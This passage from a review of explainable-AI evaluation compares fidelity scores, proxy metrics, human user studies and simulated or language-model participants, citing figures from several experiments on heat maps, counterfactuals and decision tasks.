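The factory and competition tests came closest to normal work. The factory test used the workers' own task, and the competition test used real entries and included reviewers connected with the organisation. The skin-image test was much further from normal practice because Xu and colleagues' physicians could not examine the rash or ask when it appeared, which can help a doctor catch a classifier's mistake.

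Of the 51 studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only four had clinicians use explanations with real patients or in nearly real conditions. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and GradCAM heat maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19 pneumonia. According to the review, they did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. In another, clinicians at three centres became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound video. Ud Din and colleagues report no comparison with unexplained predictions for either study, so neither result isolates the effect of the explanations.

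The review also found no study that measured what happened to patients, or that followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they get better at using explanations or start to ignore them. A hospital could randomly assign shifts to receive predictions with or without explanations, then compare missed diagnoses and unnecessary follow-up tests over several months.

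## Whether cheap measures predict what people achieve

Few hospitals will run a trial lasting several months to compare two kinds of explanation, so most developers will choose between them using cheaper tests. This is reasonable if explanations that do well on proxy measures also do well in usability tests, and those that do well in usability tests lead to better decisions in real work.

### Heat maps scored by computers and by people

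In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity scores with people's ability to predict an image classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images. Some had heat maps while they studied, but nobody had them during the tests.

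In one of the three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people could not tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the accuracy of people who had studied heat maps divided by that of people who had not, combined over the three rounds. A figure above 1 means the heat maps helped.

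| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers part of the image and records the change in score) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo map, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

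In the last round of the husky task, GradCAM raised accuracy from 62.9% to 84.1%. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues scored each method's fidelity with the deletion test and found at most a weak relation between a method's fidelity and how useful it was. The relation may even have been negative, since some of the methods with the best fidelity scores were among the least useful. But heat maps helped in only two tasks, and with six methods in each, the comparison has only 12 data points, so a slight negative trend could easily be due to chance.

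The researchers also considered whether the maps were too complex, estimating complexity from how well each map's image file compressed. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but the result for the leaves was inconclusive. They preferred the explanation that a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not what about those parts mattered. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know which ear shape indicates a kit fox. Measurements from a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people supported this explanation, since heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike. A developer could run this check without participants, but it has been tried on only three tasks, which is too few to rely on it.

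People may also succeed with a poor heat map because they can see the answer for themselves. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heat map. On everyday objects, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone and 72.6% when they also saw a GradCAM heat map. They did about as well (72.1%) when the heat map came from a separate program that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

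Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy with three common scores for heat maps. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday objects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dog breeds and for a second method on both kinds of image.

These correlations are weak evidence against fidelity measures, because the scores measured plausibility, based on how well a heat map overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for images the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore could not reflect whether a heat map helped people reject wrong labels.

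Even a zero correlation between a real fidelity score and what people achieve would be ambiguous. Accurate explanations might not help people, or they might help but the score fails to identify them. The second possibility is realistic, since Shanklin and colleagues proved that fidelity measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Fidelity at four fixed levels

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and colleagues removed this ambiguity by setting the explanations' fidelity. Their 200 participants saw curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve had 200 points and many random bumps, but the class depended only on one stretch of 30 points, where a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. These peaks and valleys were about as large as the random bumps, so people could not easily find the right stretch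 without help.

A heat map marked part of each curve. For one group, it covered the right stretch completely. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place, without changing its colour, size or general appearance. Even a perfect map did not reveal the answer, because people still had to notice whether the curve formed a peak or a valley there. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers to 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

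| Fidelity | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Baer and colleagues decided that a loss of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. They planned five comparisons before collecting any data.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
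|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

Fidelity therefore affected how well people could predict the AI, but not at every step. The true loss between 100% and 85% could be anything from nothing to almost 15 points, so this comparison does not show that small errors are harmless. This matters because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

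They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% fidelity, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation for the flat result below 70% is that accuracy could hardly fall further, since people were only 4.4 points above guessing at 70% fidelity. In an easier task, accuracy might have continued to fall.

Scores also varied widely around the averages. Even with heat maps of perfect fidelity, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, only 12 could correctly describe what the AI was detecting. With 70% or 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 75% right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

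Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to these differences, and a developer could have learned very little from them about whether faulty explanations had misled people. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell only from 59% with perfect heat maps to 37% with the worst ones. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly negligible when the maps contained errors.

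### Why fixed levels show more than correlations

Colin and colleagues compared explanation methods that differ in more than fidelity. GradCAM, for example, produces smooth patches, while plain gradients produce scattered dots. If people do better with GradCAM, the reason might be its fidelity, its simpler appearance or both. Two methods may also be too similar in fidelity to produce a visible difference in people's performance. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighted area and randomly assigned people to the four levels, so the loss of accuracy must have come from the misplaced highlighting or from chance.

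Earlier experiments had also controlled whether explanations were correct, but they only compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Baer and colleagues describe one in which people identified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate. That result doesn't show whether the incorrect explanations worsened people's understanding of the AI or changed how much they trusted it. It also doesn't show whether improving a method from 85% to 90% fidelity is worth a developer's effort.

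This control made the experiment less realistic. Instead of a trained classifier, it used a simulated AI that followed a simple rule and was always right. Every group received heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether a map with 55% fidelity is worse than no map. Most importantly, Baer and colleagues knew each map's true fidelity and did not have to estimate it. They showed that fidelity can matter to people, but not that a deletion test or any other common measure would have detected the difference.

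### Seven measures of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested proxy measures against people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for classifiers of poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and selected 85 of them. For each one, they calculated seven measures:

| Measure | What it calculates |
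|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features changed |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance to the five most similar training cases |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly two different classifiers agree on the new class |
| Trust score | The distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the new class |
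| Completeness | How much of the five most important features' SHAP attribution belongs to features that changed |

For the loan applicant with all three problems, a counterfactual that clears the missed payment and the debt has a sparsity of 2. If those two problems have SHAP values of 0.3 each and the third has 0.2, the counterfactual's completeness is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75%.

The 167 participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the classifier's prediction seemed accurate. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five ratings into one quality score. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated statistically significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

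Pooling the three subjects hid some stronger correlations, which were negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. For mushrooms, several measures, including diversity, had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, diversity and two other measures had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52 with several ratings. There was no clear pattern for heart disease. A developer who found that a measure worked for mushrooms would therefore have no reason to expect the same result for obesity.

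Combining the measures did not make them good predictors of people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and tested the models on counterfactuals left out of the fitting. Even the best kind of model did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time. Their most detailed example is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination there used three measures and accounted for 33% of the variation, though luck may have inflated this figure because it was the best of many attempts. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

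With 25 or 30 counterfactuals for each subject, the study had an 80% chance of finding a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.50. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a correlation below 0.30 would be of little practical use anyway, which is fair, but they could easily have missed one of 0.40. The small samples also make the failure of the combined models less informative, because a model with seven measures can easily fit chance patterns in 25 cases. The results are good evidence that no measure correlates strongly with people's ratings across all three subjects, but much weaker evidence that the measures contain no useful information.

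It is also unclear how closely a proxy measure should agree with people's ratings of explanations. In several experiments, people liked explanations that taught them little, so a measure could disagree with their ratings and still identify the explanations that help them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that proxy measures did not predict clarity or confidence in their study of case reviews, but they left this question open.

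### From predicting an AI to making decisions

Fewer studies have directly examined the second link, between usability tests and real decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that researchers have not made this connection very explicit. The survey's main evidence is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which tested the same explanations in both kinds of task.

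Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. In the simplified task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people made the judgement themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation.

Each explanation showed either pictures of four meals that the AI rated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. If the AI misclassified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the pictures would show fries and the list would name them. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

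| Task | Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predict the AI | Trusted more by | 58% | 42% |
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Make the decision | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Make the decision | Trusted more by | 35% | 65% |
| Make the decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Make the decision | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

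People preferred explanations that showed similar meals when they had to predict the AI's answer, but preferred ingredient lists when they had to make the decision themselves. In the decision task, they followed 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations when shown ingredient lists, compared with 37% when shown similar meals. A company that chose the explanation its users preferred in the decision task would therefore have chosen the one that led to more over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

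They suspect that attention explains the change in preferences. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can just accept the recommendation. People in the simplified task found ingredient lists more mentally demanding, so people in the decision task may have trusted the AI instead of checking them.

An interview study gave some support to this idea. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. But most were graduate students who took part in person, so they may have differed from the online participants in more than attention.

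The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against measuring how well people predict an AI. People were equally accurate with both forms of explanation in the simplified task, and their overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly either. The simplified task did not reveal how the forms differed when the AI was wrong, and that difference could matter a great deal in practice. But a single comparison of two forms cannot show how often prediction tests choose the wrong explanation.

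*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) argues that prediction tests are also likely to overestimate how much explanations help. In that experiment, people noticed more of an AI's mistakes when they were forced to think about its advice. A prediction test similarly forces people to think, so they may get more from an explanation there than they would at work. The results also suggest that explanations requiring more effort may lose more of their value when people are free to ignore them, so the test may not reliably show developers which explanation to choose.

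### Proxy measures as a filter

Fidelity measures can still be useful even if they correlate only weakly with how well people perform. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations with serious errors performed close to chance. A developer could therefore use a fidelity measure to reject the worst explanations, then test the rest on people. Researchers can't expect fidelity to correlate strongly with people's performance among methods that have already passed such a filter, just as height may predict little about success among professional basketball players.

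The filter needs a cutoff, and these experiments do not provide one. A 70% overlap between a heat map and the correct part of a curve cannot be converted into a score on a deletion test. If worthless explanations reliably score low on the measure, the developer could instead reject any method that does not score clearly better than random maps.

Filtering explanations by fidelity could also reject useful hints, such as the highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. Rejecting them would be a mistake if the only aim is a correct decision, but presenting a low-fidelity hint as an account of the AI's reasoning would be misleading.

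An audit requires explanations with high fidelity, meaning that they accurately reflect how the classifier works. Suppose a bank employee has to find out whether a loan classifier uses gender. An explanation that omits gender when the classifier uses it has failed, even if it helps loan officers make better decisions. Evidence from other tasks that people perform equally well with accurate and inaccurate explanations would be irrelevant to the audit. A usability test is still worthwhile after a fidelity test, because the employee also has to notice gender in the explanation.

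### Matching the measure to the use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 people with experience of financial investment. Participants rated how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for each of several purposes, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the combined averages for four of the qualities.

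| Purpose | Fidelity | Stability | Easy to understand | Shows the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.31 |
| Adjusting how it works | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.72 | 4.34 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.03 |
| Auditing it | 4.66 | 3.97 | 3.60 | 4.06 |

People rated fidelity as clearly the most important quality for audits, but slightly below ease of understanding for judging what an AI can do. Openness about an explanation's limitations was among the top-rated qualities for every purpose, although few researchers measure it. Compactness, which complexity counts are meant to measure, came second from last overall, with an average rating of 3.22.

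Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A developer would multiply a method's score for each quality by that quality's importance rating and add the results. This makes the intended use explicit, but it lets one quality compensate for another. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.5 for ease of understanding, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.95. With the weights for an audit, A gets 0.9 × 4.66 + 0.5 × 3.60, or 5.99, and B gets 6.22. The auditor would choose B, despite its lower fidelity, because its explanations are easier to understand. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum fidelity score and using the weights only to choose among the methods that reach it.

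The ratings are opinions, and people may be wrong about what would help them. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, measured people's performance instead. They built explanations with particular properties and gave them to people with different tasks. Fidelity was important for finding out whether an AI had used a forbidden feature and for predicting its answers. Stability was important for predicting how an answer would change if the input changed. The bank would therefore put fidelity first when an employee checks for discrimination, and give stability more weight when a refused applicant wants to know what to change.

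## Software in place of human participants

Testing every promising explanation on every task would take more participants than most developers can recruit. Some researchers therefore use software in place of participants for a first round of tests. A program receives what a participant would see and tries to do the same task, so its score, unlike a fidelity or complexity score, depends on the task.

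### A program that learns the task

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) set out the method in general form. The researcher first chooses a question for participants and works out the correct answer for many cases, often by running the classifier. A bank might ask whether clearing a missed payment would by itself reverse a refusal. The researcher then assembles what a participant would see for each case, such as the applicant's file and an explanation, trains a program on some of the cases with their correct answers, and scores the program's answers for new cases. The researcher does this for each kind of explanation, and once with no explanation. A higher score means the explanation carries more of the information the task needs.

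Chen and colleagues compared programs with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, and the human scores came from Hase and Bansal's students. In the second, participants saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and judged whether the price would rise if the piece were longer. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data contained the fault with age 38 that Kaur and colleagues had planted. For each of the last two tasks, 80 people practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 without it.

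| Task | Information shown | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the classifier | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the classifier | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the classifier | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of length | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Judge the effect of length | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Judge the effect of length | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
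| Judge the effect of length | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Detect the fault | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| Detect the fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Detect the fault | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The first comparison is the weakest. The program saw LIME's explanation of the case it had to predict. Such an explanation gives away much of the answer, so Hase and Bansal had withheld them from their students. The human figures also combine the students' forward and counterfactual tests. In the other two tasks, people and programs worked from the same material, and the large differences between explanations were statistically significant among people too.

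LIME suits the furniture question because it estimates how the price changes among items similar to this one, so the sign of its number for length usually gives the answer. SHAP instead compares the item with an average one, so its number for length can be positive even if a longer table would cost less.

### Why people score lower

The program's accuracy is closer to an upper limit on people's accuracy than to a forecast of it. For example, the bank asks whether clearing a missed payment would reverse a refusal. In the loan classifier, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.6 when clearing it would reverse the refusal and 0.3 when high debt would still cause one. A program could learn this rule from a few examples and never make a mistake. A person would be more likely to subtract the value from the score, which gives the wrong answer for some applicants with both problems.

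The program also reads every number, and it is not affected by fatigue, trust in the explanation or habits from an earlier job. Chen and colleagues deliberately left these factors out, and they advise researchers to ignore small differences between programs' scores.

An explanation can also mislead people without misleading a program. People who saw SHAP values for the furniture were right only 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In pilot tests, many people had assumed that a positive number for length meant a longer item would cost more. The same assumption may have lowered accuracy in the main study, though people who saw SHAP values did not do significantly worse than people without explanations. A program trained on the correct answers would learn to ignore the number or reverse its meaning.

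The upper limit is not strict, because a program may fail to learn something that people could. After 16 training examples with LIME explanations, one type of program judged the effect of length correctly 94.5% of the time, and another only 48%. A developer should therefore try several programs before rejecting an explanation.

A program's high score at predicting a classifier's decisions doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. If an explanation showed a red dot for every refusal and a green dot for every acceptance, a program could predict every decision from the dots alone. Chen and colleagues recommend checking fidelity and stability separately.

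### Simulated fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the second experiment with professional fraud analysts. From the transactions the analysts had reviewed, they used 1,000 to train random forests and another 500 to test them. The table gives percent dollar regret, so lower is better. Every row uses the same classifier on a different set of transactions.

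| Information shown | Classifier alone | Program | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the programs' decisions, which matches the result for the analysts. This agreement is only modest support for using programs in place of people, since two small experiments can easily both miss a real difference. LIME came last with both programs and analysts, but the classifier alone also did worst on LIME's transactions, so those transactions may have been harder.

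The programs did not behave much like particular analysts. They were no better than the classifier's own fraud score at predicting which transactions an analyst would decline. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts use outside knowledge and lack the time to examine every detail.

The researchers also used the programs to test a new display that hid the transaction, with its 112 features, and showed only the score and the six features in the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%), rose slightly with SHAP (9.7%) and rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore work faster from a short list chosen by TreeInterpreter. Nobody has tested this with analysts, who said in interviews that many features matter about equally when a purchase is legitimate.

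### Searching for the properties a task needs

When LIME ranks above SHAP in a simulation, researchers can't tell from the ranking what made LIME better. Nofshin and colleagues therefore built attributions with chosen properties. One kind had the highest possible fidelity. The others were sparse (with few nonzero numbers), stable, or both, and as accurate as those restrictions allowed.

Their simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels of questions. It rounded numbers to one significant figure and learned each task from ten examples, because the researchers assumed people could not absorb much more in one session. As with people, fidelity mattered for detecting a forbidden feature, and stability for predicting the effect of a changed input. For forward simulation, high-fidelity and sparse explanations worked equally well. When the researchers let the tree use only the two largest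 attributions, to imitate someone short of time, sparse explanations worked best.

Nofshin and colleagues then gave people the same tasks, presented as puzzles about the health of imaginary aliens. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each combination of task and explanation. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven were statistically significant among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half, and none went the opposite way. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from groups of about five people selected by their scores. The researchers had also favoured test questions on which the simulated user did better with the explanation predicted to work better.

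Nofshin and colleagues report that results from human participants confirmed the prediction about time pressure, but none of the five differences predicted for that condition was significant among all participants.

The participants' written strategies show that a simulation can predict people's results correctly but for the wrong reason. Stable explanations helped the tree because they described the AI's general trend. Some people ignored these explanations and worked out good rules from the training examples, perhaps because explanations that never changed were easy to dismiss. People also detected the forbidden feature better than the tree did. They checked whether the feature's attribution was exactly zero, while the tree had learned a higher cutoff and missed small effects.

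### Language models as judges

A language model needs no training for each new task, and it can answer a questionnaire. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral with 38 people. The people and the models classified six iris flowers with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers, or with no explanation, and rated five statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." The researchers ran each model 38 times to match the number of people.

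People and models all gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation, but this is an easy result for a model to reproduce. The comparison between LIME and similar flowers was a harder test. GPT-4o's ratings of the two differed significantly on all five statements, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any. GPT-4o's ratings also varied very little from run to run, so 38 runs were a poor substitute for 38 people with different opinions.

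Explanations significantly improved people's accuracy but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's. The prompt included the average measurements of both species, so GPT-4o may not have needed an explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready to replace human judges.

Language models can also give high ratings to explanations with low fidelity. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations of programs that play a survival game. A language model read each explanation and wrote five predictions of how the program would act if the situation changed in a particular way. The researchers then ran the program to check the predictions. Explanations from one system scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for informativeness, relevance and fluency, but only 17% of the predictions based on them came true. When the system first tested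 its claims by running the program, 46% came true.

A poor explanation is less likely to score well on this test than in a rating, because the correct answers come from the classifier being explained. However, the evaluating software may already contain information about the subject. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and rearrest, a language model that wrote explanations without examining the classifier scored 0.74, the highest of any method, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its explanations described what such classifiers usually do. After Kim and colleagues removed the number of past crimes from the rearrest data and retrained the classifier, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. They have not tested whether people make better predictions from high-scoring explanations.

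### Language models as participants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat an experiment in which people had rated explanations, predicted an app's answers and stated their confidence. The best two models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. They did well on the predictions and badly on confidence. Results depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers and on how the researchers averaged its runs. A researcher running a new study would have no human results for comparison, and so would not know which settings to choose.

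*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest check so far. It adapted five human studies for 14 language models, which improved a classifier, learned a rule, made decisions with advice, and rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal or to watch a recommended film. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, with a range of 0.31 to 0.88 across models. More capable models were not clearly better substitutes for human participants. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 and the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, though the uncertainty is large.

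The average of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions would produce a positive correlation half the time. The loan figure measures whether models, like people, were less willing to make larger changes, and does not compare the models' ratings with people's.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. A model that scores 20 points too high with the first and 17 too high with the second gets 84% and 76%, which preserves the order. If it scored 30 points too high with the second, it would get 89% and reverse the order. The order stays correct as long as the model's two errors differ by less than the gap between people's scores. Rankings are least dependable when that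 gap is small, as it often is in studies of explanations. The method also worked less well on a text task where the models did well without help, which left little room for an explanation to improve their scores.

Running a model more times makes its ranking more consistent but doesn't bring it closer to people's rankings. Research on other subjects also suggests caution. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. They recommend checking models against people for every new use. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate 30 people because it showed signs of bias and a lack of depth.

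### Deciding which explanations to drop

Simulations are most useful for discarding explanations. If several well-trained programs do no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks information needed for the task, and a developer can spend the budget for participants on testing other explanations. The developer should discard only clear failures, because a discarded explanation is never tested with people, so nobody will find out if it would have helped them.

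A good result in a simulation justifies a test with people but cannot replace one. The fraud analysts, for instance, had different habits when reading explanations. A programmer could build these habits into a simulated analyst, but would first have to learn from real analysts that the habits exist and how common they are. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues accept that their method cannot measure real trust, such as a doctor's willingness to rely on a system when treating patients.
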